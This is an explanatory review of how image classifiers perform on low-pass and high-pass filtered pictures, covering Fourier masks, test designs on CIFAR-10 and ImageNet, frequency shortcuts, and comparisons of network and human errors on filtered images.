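# Image classifier accuracy on low-pass and high-pass filtered images

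## How images are filtered by frequency, and three ways to test a classifier on them

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as cats, trucks and container ships. Nearly every classifier in this research is a neural network. A researcher gives the network a training set of labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The researcher then runs the network on a test set of pictures not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly.

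Since 2017, researchers have also tested classifiers on filtered pictures. They split each picture into coarse content (broad patches of light and colour) and fine detail (edges, fur, grain), remove one, and measure accuracy on what remains. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) obtained useful accuracy from networks whose input looked nearly blank to people. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) found classes that a network could still recognise from 5% of an image's frequencies. How the researchers filtered the pictures, and which pictures they used for training and which for testing, determines whether these results show that ordinary networks classify ordinary pictures by detail that people cannot see.

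Most of the results come from two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Yedla and Dubey, 2020, *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks under High and Low Frequency*). ImageNet has 1,000 categories and larger pictures, which researchers normally crop to 224 by 224 pixels, and its 50,000 validation pictures serve as the test set. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The networks are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small pattern detectors across the image, and many are from the ResNet family.

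### Pictures as sums of waves

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness or colour varies across an image. A clear sky varies slowly and so has low spatial frequency; the stripes of a zebra vary much faster. The tool for separating the two is the Fourier transform. As Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, explain, it rewrites an image as a weighted sum of sinusoidal waves and gives, for each frequency, the amount of that wave in the image. For a grey picture X with H rows and W columns, Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, define the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform by a formula equivalent to

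$$F(k,l)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{HW}}\sum_{m=0}^{W-1}\sum_{n=0}^{H-1}X(m,n)\,\exp\left[-2\pi i\left(\frac{km}{W}+\frac{ln}{H}\right)\right]$$

Here X(m,n) is the brightness of the pixel in column m and row n, i is the square root of −1, and the exponential is a wave that completes k cycles across the width of the picture and l cycles down its height. The double sum multiplies the picture by that wave, pixel by pixel, and adds the products to give one complex number, called a coefficient. The coefficient's size gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the position of the crests. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 coefficients, one for each pixel in number, and the inverse transform rebuilds the picture from them exactly. A colour picture has red, green and blue channels, each with its own transform.

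The coefficient at k = l = 0, called the DC term, belongs to a wave with no cycles, so it records only the average brightness. Researchers usually rearrange the grid of coefficients to put the DC term in the centre, so that distance from the centre equals spatial frequency in cycles per image. Nearly all the other coefficients come in mirror pairs, (k, l) and (−k, −l), because pixel values are real numbers and a real-valued wave requires both members of a pair.

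### Masks, with a worked example

To filter a picture, one transforms it, multiplies every coefficient by the matching entry of a mask (a grid of the same size), and transforms back. Jo and Bengio's mask has ones inside a circle around the centre and zeros outside it:

$$M_r[i,j]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\sqrt{(i-W/2)^2+(j-H/2)^2}\le r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The mask M_r makes a low-pass filter, which keeps the frequencies up to the cut-off r and deletes the rest. The mask 1 − M_r does the reverse and makes a high-pass filter. Since the transform is linear, the low-pass and high-pass images add up to the original, pixel by pixel.

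Take a CIFAR-10 picture and set r to 4. The centre of the grid is at (16, 16), and 49 grid points lie within four steps of it: the DC term and 24 mirror pairs. The low-pass picture therefore uses 49 of the 1,024 coefficients, about 5%, and shows a soft blur with no more than four cycles of light and dark from one side to the other. With r = 12 the count rises to 441 (43%), and with r = 16 to 795 (78%). At radius 16 the circle already touches the sides of the grid, and the missing 22% sits in the four corners, where the fine diagonal patterns are. (A full circle of radius 16 covers 797 points, but a grid 32 wide runs from −16 to +15, so two of them fall off the edge.)

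Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran CIFAR-10 experiments at these radii and at r = 8. They discard the imaginary part of whatever the inverse transform returns. With a circular mask that costs nothing, because the circle keeps or deletes each mirror pair as a whole and the imaginary part is mere rounding error. (Haohan Wang, of this 2019 paper, and Shunxin Wang, of the 2023 paper, are different people.)

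### Where the energy is

The number of coefficients gives a poor idea of how much of a picture survives. For that one wants energy, the squared size of the coefficients, and photographs have most of theirs near the centre of the grid. Jo and Bengio give the rule as a power law,

$$P(w)\propto\frac{A}{|w|^{2-\eta}}$$

where w is the frequency, P its power, and A and η depend on the type of image, with η usually small. So each doubling of the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) dates the first reports of this to 1987 and repeats a standard explanation, that a photograph is a collage of independent objects whose sizes themselves follow a power law. The rule has held up well: *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) again found a slope close to −2, over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. (A "1/f spectrum", the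 phrase in many papers, normally refers to amplitude, which is the square root of power.)

The distribution of energy across frequencies varies with the subject. *Image statistics substantiate Gaudí’s naturalistic design principles* gives a mean amplitude slope of 1.01 for natural scenes and 1.55 for contemporary buildings, so the buildings have even less of their energy in fine detail. The same cut-off therefore removes a different share of energy from different kinds of picture.

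Suppose the inverse-square law held exactly on the 32 by 32 grid. Adding up the power inside each circle, with the DC term left out, gives the last column here:

| Radius of low-pass mask | Coefficients kept | Share of the 1,024 | Share of energy, mean excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 | 5% | about 54% |
| 12 | 441 | 43% | about 88% |
| 16 | 795 | 78% | 96–97% |

These figures are rough because real pictures depart from the law, but the mismatch between the last two columns is genuine. Five per cent of the coefficients can hold over half the energy. The high-pass picture at r = 12 looks so faint because it keeps only about an eighth of the energy, even though it keeps 57% of the coefficients.

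The same lopsidedness affects anyone who wants to cut the spectrum into frequency bands, sets of neighbouring frequencies that one treats as a unit. Rings of equal width would leave the outer ones with hardly any signal. *Beyond Compression* (2026) therefore uses twelve rings whose radii grow by a constant factor (under an exact inverse-square law such rings hold equal energy) and defines the energy of picture x in ring Ω_k as

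$$E_k(x)=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega_k}P(i,j)}{\sum_{(i,j)\ne\text{centre}}P(i,j)}$$

with the DC term out of both sums. None of this measures how useful a band is for telling a cat from a truck. A band with 3% of the energy might separate the classes very well, or not at all, and only an experiment with a classifier can settle it.

### Choices that change the picture

The effect of a cut-off radius depends on the size of the image. A radius of 12 keeps 43% of the coefficients of a 32-pixel picture, but at ImageNet's 224 pixels it keeps only 441 of 50,176, which is under 1%. The right radius also depends on the pictures, even when they are the same size. Jo and Bengio wanted filtered images that people could still recognise, and chose a radius of 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Images in both sets are 32 pixels wide, so these radii keep 37% and 6% of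 the coefficients respectively.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* avoids the size problem by giving the cut-off f as a fraction of half the image side. Its mask is a square that keeps a share of roughly f² of the coefficients, which is about 1% at a cut-off of 0.1 and a quarter at 0.5. The square keeps about 27% more coefficients than the largest circle that fits inside it, and the extra ones are all diagonal waves. In the published code, the square extends one step further on the negative side than on the positive, so some waves are kept without their mirror partner, and dropping the imaginary part leaves them at half strength. This should matter only at the smallest cut-offs.

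Yin and colleagues also use squares, but their high-pass filter of "bandwidth" B keeps a square of width B around the *highest* frequency. A larger B therefore makes a milder filter, whereas a larger r in the 2019 paper by Haohan Wang and colleagues makes a harsher one. One of the CIFAR-10 models that Yin and colleagues trained has a high-pass filter of bandwidth 31 in front of it. On a 32-by-32 grid, this filter removes only 63 of the 1,024 coefficients, those in the single row and column through the centre. They represent the mean brightness and the waves that run exactly across or exactly down the picture.

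Then there is the edge of the mask. When it jumps from one to zero, ripples appear in the picture. University of Nevada, Reno's *Spatial Processing for Frequency Filters* derives the reason: back in the image, a sharp cut-off turns into a sinc function, a central peak with oscillations that swing between positive and negative on either side, and the filter smears every pixel into that shape. Next to a strong edge the ripples show up as faint parallel lines, an effect that engineers call ringing. The lines were not in the photograph, and a classifier may respond to them all the same. A gradual edge avoids the problem. In a demonstration from Harvey Mudd College, a smooth-edged Butterworth filter eliminates the ringing, and Stellenbosch University's *Image enhancement in the frequency domain* makes the same point for the Gaussian mask,

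$$H(D)=e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where D is the distance from the centre. The price is that a Gaussian has no clean cut-off. It still passes 61% of a wave's amplitude at D = σ and 14% at twice that distance, so a "low-pass" picture of this kind retains some fine detail at reduced strength.

Ordinary blurring is a Gaussian low-pass filter. Blurring an image N pixels wide with a standard deviation of s pixels is equivalent to applying a Gaussian mask with σ = N/(2πs) cycles per image. For an image 224 pixels wide, a blur of 2.5 pixels gives a σ of about 14. For one 32 pixels wide, the same blur gives a σ of about 2, which leaves little more than a few blobs.

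Shrinking a picture is also a low-pass filter, though it is easy to overlook. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found that it explains much of why Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had turned into a classifier, makes unusually human-like mistakes. Earlier work had suggested Imagen's generative training as the cause, but Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels. When Wolff and colleagues shrank an ordinary classifier's input to that size and enlarged it again, its mistakes became more human-like than Imagen's, while its accuracy on a benchmark of distorted pictures fell from 78% to 75%. A blur of 2.5 pixels made the mistakes even more human-like and lowered accuracy by another three points. Routine ImageNet preparation also resizes images before any deliberate filtering starts.

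High-pass filtering deletes the DC term, so the average brightness falls to zero and many pixels turn negative. A screen cannot show negative brightness, so the pixel values have to be adjusted for display. University of Winnipeg's *Digital Image Processing* (2022) sets negative values to zero and notes that the printed picture is then not a true representation. Clipping the values this way puts some low frequencies back, including a mean above zero. For display, Yin and colleagues instead subtract the pixel mean and divide by the pixel standard deviation, which makes faint traces visible.

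The filtered images in a paper's figures may differ from what the network receives. Haohan Wang and colleagues rescale the filtered training images to the usual pixel range before training. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* does not rescale its filtered images and applies only the fixed per-channel normalisation that each network had in training. Rescaling gives the network a strong pattern of edges, whereas without it the input is close to a black photograph. I would expect that difference alone to change accuracy a good deal, though neither paper isolates its effect.

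The borders of the image cause a smaller distortion. The transform treats an image as if it repeated endlessly, so the left edge meets the right edge and the top meets the bottom. Imperial College London's *The 2D Fourier Transform* notes that the mismatch adds high frequencies to the spectrum. The usual remedy is to fade the image out towards its edges.

High-pass accuracy in one paper is often not comparable with high-pass accuracy in another. Even within one paper, it can vary widely with the filter settings. Yedla and Dubey took a ResNet-50 with 94.95% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures and ran it on 18 high-pass versions of the same test set, varying only the standard deviation and width of a Gaussian filter. Accuracy ranged from 14.04% to 93.63%. The gap can be even wider between papers. Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scores 93.78% with a bandwidth-31 filter, while a model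 from Haohan Wang and colleagues scores 9.97%, no better than guessing, with a high-pass filter at r = 12. The scores differ partly because the first filter deletes 63 coefficients and the second deletes 441, and partly because of what the researchers used for training and testing.

### Matched, shifted and crossed tests

In a matched test, the researcher trains and tests the model on images filtered in the same way, as Yin and colleagues did. The model can adapt to the filtered images during training, so its score indicates how much predictive information the remaining frequencies contain, meaning how much a model trained to use them can learn about the class. The score is a lower bound on this information, since a better model or longer training might extract more.

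A shifted test gives filtered images to a model trained on ordinary ones, as Yedla and Dubey do with their 18 test sets. It measures how well a trained network classifies images when part of its usual input is missing. The filtered images are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training set, so accuracy can fall for reasons other than the loss of a feature the network needed.

A crossed test goes in the opposite direction, from filtered training pictures to ordinary test pictures. It measures how well what a classifier learned from one band works when the other frequencies are present. The 9.97% comes from a test of this kind, on a model that had reached 97.97% on its own high-pass training pictures. Its counterpart, which Haohan Wang and colleagues trained on low-pass pictures at the same radius, scored 75.16% on ordinary ones. Ordinary pictures have most of their energy at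 low frequencies, which were absent from the high-pass model's training, and that alone could overwhelm whatever it had learned. The low score therefore doesn't show that high frequencies contain no predictive information, and only a matched test could determine whether they do.

Jo and Bengio used all three designs. They trained networks on ordinary images, on low-pass images, and on images with about a tenth of the coefficients deleted at random, then tested each network on all three kinds.

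A feature can carry predictive information without a model relying on it. Reliance is the degree to which a given trained model's answers on ordinary images depend on the feature. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers altered MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so that the position of a single pixel revealed the correct label. Models trained on these images do badly when that pixel is removed, even though the digit's shape is still there and carries ample predictive information, because they learned to rely on the pixel instead. The same can happen with frequency bands. A matched test may show that a network can classify from fine detail, but a network trained on whole images may still make little use of that detail because broad shapes were easier to learn. None of the three designs measures reliance directly. The shifted test comes closest because it examines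 the network in question.

### Counting errors class by class

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a network makes. Suppose a test set has ten classes with 100 pictures each, and a network labels 90 of the 100 zebras and 270 of the 900 other pictures "zebra". Its true positive rate (TPR) for zebras is 90/100, or 0.9, and its false positive rate (FPR) is 270/900, or 0.3. The TPR alone would be misleading, because a network that labels every picture "zebra" has a TPR of 1, even though its FPR is also 1.

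Researchers use the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) together to look for shortcuts, which are decision rules that rely on an accidental link between pictures and labels, such as a caption printed on every photograph of one class, instead of the object itself. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies said to be enough for a model to assign a class, whatever else the image shows. To test for one, Shunxin Wang and colleagues first rank the frequencies by their importance to the network for a given class and record the top few in a mask called the dominant-frequency map. They apply that mask to every test picture, of every class, and compute the TPR and FPR for the class the mask was made for. When both are high, they infer that the network has learned a shortcut, because the retained frequencies are enough to identify the class but also lead the network to assign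 that class to pictures of other things. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) averages each rate over the classes of a ten-class subset of ImageNet to compare training methods. A high TPR with an FPR near zero does not meet this criterion, since the network can still tell the class apart from the others using only the retained frequencies.

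## What models can learn from a single frequency band, and what people see in it

Yin and colleagues tested how much a classifier can learn from part of the spectrum. They trained ResNet-50 networks on severely filtered ImageNet pictures and tested each network on new pictures with the same filter. Accuracy was above 30% when low-pass filtering had reduced the pictures to simple globs of colour, and above 50% when high-pass filtering had left them almost invisible. Guessing would give 0.1%, so both ends of the spectrum carry a lot of predictive information.

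Yin and colleagues also trained networks on images passed through milder filters, and they give exact scores for these. The width in the table is the bandwidth, which is the side length of the square of coefficients that the filter keeps.

| Pictures | Filter in training and testing | Coefficients kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 100% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | low-pass, width 15 | 22% | 92.4% |
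| CIFAR-10 | high-pass, width 31 | 94% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | none | 100% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet | low-pass, width 45 | 4% | 70.8% |
| ImageNet | high-pass, width 223 | 99% | 75.0% |

The low-pass result on ImageNet is remarkable because the network lost only about five points of accuracy even though it never received 96% of the coefficients. The high-pass rows are much less informative because those filters remove so little.

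Networks with similar scores on clean pictures can have learned very different things. Yin and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of damage such as blur, noise and fog. The low-pass network averaged 83% and the high-pass network 68%, although their scores on clean pictures were within two points of each other. Under Gaussian blur, the low-pass network scored 89% and an ordinary network 73%. Under reduced contrast, the ordinary network did better, scoring 82% to the low-pass network's 69%.

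*Dissecting the High Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Abello, 2021) summarizes the high-pass result with an important condition, that high frequencies can suffice if a classifier is trained exclusively on them. Yin and colleagues go further, writing that because such features help with classification, it is not so surprising that models use them. That may well be true, but their training on filtered images measured the predictive information in those features, not whether models rely on them.

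### Training on one band, testing on whole pictures

Haohan Wang and colleagues ran a test whose results seem to support the opposite conclusion. They trained ResNet-18 networks on low-pass or high-pass CIFAR-10 pictures, rescaled to the usual pixel range, and tested all the networks on unfiltered pictures. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Cut-off radius | Low-pass: training accuracy | Low-pass: accuracy on ordinary test pictures | High-pass: training accuracy | High-pass: accuracy on ordinary test pictures |
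|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% | 61.7% | 98.9% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 71.5% | 97.7% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 97.9% | 75.2% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 98.4% | 77.1% | 93.8% | 12.8% |

They conclude that low frequencies are much more "generalizable" than high ones, and use this to explain why networks learn coarse patterns first during training. The conclusion is right in the narrow sense that what a network learns from blurred pictures carries over to whole pictures, while what it learns from fine detail mostly doesn't. But the table cannot show that fine detail lacks predictive information, and some of its numbers make that implausible.

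The high-pass network at radius 4 was trained on pictures that kept 975 of the 1,024 coefficients and, if the inverse-square law holds, nearly half the energy. The filter removed only the broadest patches. The network's 20% score seems too low to reflect how much those pictures reveal about their class.

The high-pass scores also rise from 9.2% at radius 8 to 12.8% at radius 16. Every frequency in the radius-16 pictures is also in the radius-8 pictures, so increasing the radius can't add predictive information. The difference is small and may be partly luck in training, but a good measure of information shouldn't increase with the radius here.

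The likelier explanation is the mismatch between training and testing. At radius 12, the high-pass part holds about an eighth of a picture's energy, so its pixel values have roughly a third of the usual spread. If the rescaling restored the usual spread, the network trained on fine detail nearly three times as strong as in any ordinary picture. In the test it then received that detail at natural strength, along with coarse content that had about seven times as much energy and that it had never learned to handle. The low-pass network had an easier test, because it received its familiar coarse content at close to full strength with only a modest amount of unfamiliar detail. Its scores rise with the radius both because the training pictures contain more information and because they look more like the test pictures.

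The high training accuracies don't settle the matter, since a network can memorise its training set. The table omits each high-pass network's accuracy on high-pass *test* pictures.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) report a stark case of the same failure in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained networks on many kinds of distorted picture but left out one kind of noise, either uniform noise (a random amount added to every pixel) or salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white). The two look much alike to people. The networks' accuracy on the omitted noise was 11% to 14%, where guessing among the 16 categories gives about 6%. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the pictures held plenty of predictive information that the other networks had not learned to extract.

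The matched result on ImageNet cannot fill the gap in the CIFAR-10 table. A CIFAR-10 picture has no horizontal or vertical wave finer than 16 cycles per image, so a high-pass filter at radius 12 leaves little except detail at the scale of single pixels. An ImageNet picture has waves of up to 112 cycles in each direction, so a high-pass filter can leave outlines, fur and lettering. Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 filter is far too mild to help. These two papers therefore leave open how well a network could classify CIFAR-10 from frequencies above radius 12. Wang and colleagues' theory requires high frequencies to contain information that holds up on new pictures, so they do not claim that a network could learn nothing from them.

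### Faint detail and fine detail

Their theory also requires an assumption about people. Wang and colleagues call it A1: people perceive only the low-frequency part of a picture, while a CNN perceives both parts. In symbols, with x for the picture, x_l for its low-frequency part and f(·; H) for the label a person would give,

$$f(\mathbf{x};\mathcal{H})=f(\mathbf{x}_l;\mathcal{H})$$

They say that the assumption holds in some cases and point to eight CIFAR-10 pictures split at radius 12. The low-pass versions look almost identical to the originals, and the high-pass versions are barely perceptible.

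The equation is a weaker claim than the sentence. It requires only that people can do without the fine detail when they have the rest of the picture, which the eight examples support. It would be true even of someone who recognised a truck equally well from a blurred version and from its outlines alone, so it doesn't show whether people can see or use fine detail on its own. The assumption also depends heavily on the cut-off. It is reasonable at radius 12, but at radius 4 the "imperceptible" part would contain nearly every edge in the picture.

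High-pass pictures are hard to see largely because they are faint. Contrast, the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern, is independent of spatial frequency. Small black print on white paper, for example, is high in both. A high-pass photograph has fine detail and low contrast, so an observer who sees a blank grey square cannot tell which of the two made the picture invisible.

Vision scientists separate them with the contrast sensitivity function. They show an observer a grating of light and dark stripes and find the lowest contrast at which the observer can detect it. Sensitivity is one divided by that contrast, so a sensitivity of 100 means the stripes become visible at 1% contrast. The function gives sensitivity at each spatial frequency, measured in cycles per degree of the visual field. Unlike cycles per image, cycles per degree depend on how far away the observer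 sits.

Wolff and colleagues use a version that D. H. Kelly fitted in 1979 to measurements with moving and flickering gratings:

$$G(\alpha,v)=\left(6.1+7.3\left|\log_{10}\frac{v}{3}\right|^{3}\right)v\,\alpha^{2}\exp\left(-\frac{2\alpha(v+2)}{45.9}\right)$$

Here α is 2π times the frequency in cycles per degree, and v is the speed of the pattern across the retina in degrees per second. At a fixed speed, the α² term raises sensitivity as the stripes get finer, until the exponential takes over and pulls it down. The peak falls at α = 45.9/(v + 2), which for a nearly still pattern is between 3 and 4 cycles per degree. (Wolff and colleagues print the formula with plain cycles per degree in place of α. That would put the peak above 20, and is presumably a slip in the text.)

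Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture fills 3 degrees of the visual field, roughly a 5-centimetre square seen from a metre away. Wang and colleagues' cut-off of 12 cycles per image is then 4 cycles per degree, and the finest diagonal pattern in the picture has about 7.5. The supposedly imperceptible band therefore starts almost exactly where human sensitivity is highest. People's eyes can resolve this band, but they have trouble with it because a photograph contains so little of it.

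In ImageNet pictures, the finest detail is too fine as well as too faint to see. At the same viewing size, a wave of 112 cycles per image has 37 cycles per degree, where human sensitivity is very low. Halving the viewing distance would halve the number of cycles per degree.

Yin and colleagues' illustrations show the role of contrast. For display, they divide each picture's pixel values by their standard deviation, which multiplies the contrast of a faint picture by 100 if the standard deviation is 0.01. This turns what looks like a blank square into a visible pattern without adding information or moving energy from one frequency to another. A network doesn't need such rescaling, because its first layer multiplies the pixel values by learned weights, and training on faint pictures can make those weights larger.

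People may see a pattern in these pictures without being able to name the object. Yin and colleagues describe the information as "unrecognizable to humans" in the caption, but they did not test any people. The contrast sensitivity function can't show whether people would recognize the objects either, because it describes vision near the contrast threshold, and a rescaled picture is well above it. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) therefore compares models with human vision both near and above the threshold, and argues that accuracy on high-level tasks may not show whether the two share the same bottlenecks.

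### People and networks on the same filtered pictures

Geirhos and colleagues tested six people in 2018. The observers sat in a dark room and saw each greyscale picture for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a noise pattern to cut short further processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or truck. They had about ten minutes of practice. The networks, trained on ordinary ImageNet, chose among the same 16 categories.

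On both low-pass and high-pass pictures, people were more accurate than all three networks (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152), and by a larger margin than on most of the milder distortions. This fits poorly with the idea that networks simply detect fine detail and people don't. But a ResNet-50 trained on the filtered pictures beat the human observers by a large margin. This isn't an even comparison of learning from a single band, since the people had ten minutes to learn and the network had a hundred passes through the training set. It does confirm, with a human baseline, that a network can extract more from such pictures than people normally do.

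The researchers did not try to separate the effect of low contrast from the effect of showing only fine detail. They made each high-pass picture by subtracting a blurred copy from the original and adding back the average brightness, without adjusting the contrast. The harshest setting, a blur of only 0.4 pixels, removes most of the fine detail as well as the coarse content. It keeps about 16% of the amplitude of the finest horizontal wave and less than 1% of the amplitude of a wave with 12 cycles across the picture. The results are nearly uniform grey squares, so a person who fails on them may be failing because of contrast alone.

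*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including the earlier low-pass and high-pass sets. The comparison, known as the model-vs-human benchmark, used 85,120 responses from 90 people. The best models, most of them trained on far more than ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, now did better than people on 12 of the sets, including high-pass and low-contrast pictures. People still did better on the other five: low-pass pictures, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

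Edge drawings are the closest thing in the benchmark to fine detail at full contrast. Like a high-pass filter, an edge detector removes coarse shading, but it also keeps only some edges and draws them all clearly. People do better than the models on edge drawings and worse than the best models on faint high-pass pictures, as one would expect if low contrast were the main obstacle for people.

Three versions of SimCLR, a model that learns without labels, did unusually well on high-pass pictures, low-contrast pictures and noise. Geirhos and colleagues traced the gain to the random alterations, such as distorted colours, made to SimCLR's training pictures. Ordinary networks trained with labels and the same alterations improved just as much. The joint gain on low-contrast and high-pass pictures suggests that ordinary networks struggle with high-pass pictures partly because those pictures are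 faint.

None of these studies measured how accurately people recognise high-pass pictures shown at several sizes with the contrast restored, which would settle what people can recognise from high frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues chose the 200-millisecond limit to make the comparison fair to networks that process a picture in a single pass, and they note that people might do better with more time.

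### Blurring a model's input to make its mistakes more human

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on quite different pictures. The benchmark therefore also measures error consistency, the degree to which a person and a model get the same pictures right and the same pictures wrong, beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},\qquad p_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

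Here p_obs is the share of pictures on which the two are both right or both wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. κ does not depend on which wrong answer each gave.

In the 2021 results, the more accurate a model was on low-pass images, the more its errors resembled people's, almost without exception. On high-pass images, more accurate models did not make more humanlike errors, so they apparently use fine, faint detail in a way that people don't.

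In February 2026, Wolff and colleagues went further by removing fine detail from the pictures a model receives at test time, without retraining the model. Their main model was OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They blurred or shrank all the benchmark pictures and compared the model's answers with those that people had given to the unblurred versions.

| | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on the benchmark |
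|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unfiltered input | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred by 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, filter fitted to the human data | 0.38 | 73% |
| People, with one another | 0.43 | 72% |

Imagen, the image generator whose human-like mistakes prompted the study, held the previous record, and the 2.5-pixel blur halved the gap between that record and people. On pictures where shape and texture conflict, the model's preference for shape rose from 60% to 96%, the same as people's. Most of the other models Wolff and colleagues tried also became more like people. Beyond a certain strength, more blur reduced error consistency.

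The change looks bigger on the κ scale than it is. If a model and a person had the accuracies in the table on a single set of pictures (the benchmark averages over many sets), the unfiltered model would agree with the person on about 73% of the pictures, the blurred model on 75%, and a second person on 77%.

Blur would not raise the model's error consistency with people just by lowering its accuracy to the human level. Error consistency does depend on accuracy, since a model that is always right has no errors to share, and Wolff and colleagues find that models tend to be most consistent with people when their accuracy is about the same. But if the unfiltered model lost six points of accuracy through random errors, its κ would fall from 0.28 to about 0.24 under the same simplification. For κ to rise, the new errors have to fall mostly on pictures that people also get wrong. Wolff and colleagues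 also tried high-pass filters, which gave low error consistency, but accuracy fell so steeply that the comparison isn't well controlled.

Wolff and colleagues' explanation is that the blur imitates early human vision. The eye's optics and the first stages of visual processing weaken fine detail before it reaches the visual cortex. When a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, the contrast sensitivity function shifts towards lower frequencies and comes close to a plain low-pass filter. They computed the function for that duration and found that the Gaussian blur closest to it has a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels, the same value that had produced the best error consistency. Using the function itself as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from that of the best blur.

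That agreement is good evidence, but parts of it are weaker than they look. Wolff and colleagues judge how well the curves match by weighting each frequency by its typical power in photographs, so about two-thirds of the weight falls below 1 cycle per degree, or three cycles per picture. The fit is therefore little evidence about the finest detail, although they report that it does not depend on the exact weighting. They also chose the blur strength on the same benchmark they used to score it, and fitted the last filter in the table to all of the benchmark's pictures, with none held back. The 0.38 is therefore better read as an upper estimate.

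Training a network on blurred pictures seems to make its errors less like people's than blurring the pictures at test time does. Wolff and colleagues cite earlier networks trained with blur whose error consistency with people stayed below 0.2. They suggest that a network that has learned to cope with blur stops making the errors that blur causes in people.

The 2.5-pixel blur also gives a rough idea of how much detail people take in at a glance. On a 224-pixel picture, it passes 70% of the amplitude at 12 cycles per image and 14% at about 28. If the explanation is right, people in these experiments made little use of an ImageNet picture's finest detail, but they could see fairly well the frequencies just above the radius-12 cut-off that Wang and colleagues treated as the edge of human perception. These estimates apply to glimpses of a fifth of a second. With longer viewing, the contrast sensitivity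 function changes shape and people move their eyes around the picture. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing, partly because people then make too few mistakes for error consistency to be reliable.

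## Testing ordinary classifiers on filtered images

Wolff and colleagues ran a shifted test when they gave blurred pictures to a model trained on sharp ones. Jo and Bengio had used the method in 2017 to study why CNNs label new photographs very accurately yet fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly to make the network answer wrongly. Jo and Bengio suspected that CNNs score well without learning much about objects. Training and test photographs share many superficial regularities, including the way energy falls as frequency rises, and a network could exploit those instead.

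To test this, they needed to change the pictures' statistics without changing the objects. They set three conditions for such a change:

1. People recognise the objects almost as well as before.
2. The altered pictures have clearly different image statistics.
3. A network trained on one version loses accuracy on the other.

The third condition makes the study one-sided, because a filter that produced no gap would have counted as a poor choice of filter rather than as evidence against the hypothesis. The study can therefore show that such gaps exist, but not how typical they are.

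Jo and Bengio used the low-pass and random masks described earlier. The low-pass mask had a radius of 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN, and the random mask was the same for every picture. Jo and Bengio supported the first condition with example pictures and did not test people.

They then trained ResNets with 92 and 200 layers on each version of the pictures and tested every network on all the versions. The 200-layer networks had these accuracies on CIFAR-10 (the paper gives error rates):

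| Training pictures | Ordinary test | Low-pass test | Random-filter test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 76.63% | 88.74% | 18.15 |
| Low-pass | 93.65% | 92.93% | 82.91% | 10.74 |
| Random filter | 93.53% | 65.81% | 94.10% | 28.29 |
| All three together | 94.63% | 92.75% | 93.70% | 1.88 |

The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a network's accuracy on its best and worst test sets. Depth had little effect on the gap, which was 20, 12, 28 and 2 points for the 92-layer networks. The pattern was the same on SVHN, but the gaps were smaller, with a maximum of 7.9 points. The accuracy of the 200-layer network trained on unfiltered images fell from 98.1% on unfiltered images to 91.7% on low-pass images.

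Some of each gap must come from lost information, because a blurred picture is harder for any classifier. In the table's matched results, a network trained on low-pass CIFAR-10 pictures scores 92.93% on them, so lost information explains at most about 2 of the 18 points that the ordinary network loses. The same calculation for SVHN gives about 3 of the 6.4 points, so nearly half of that gap could come from the harsher filter, which keeps only 6% of the coefficients.

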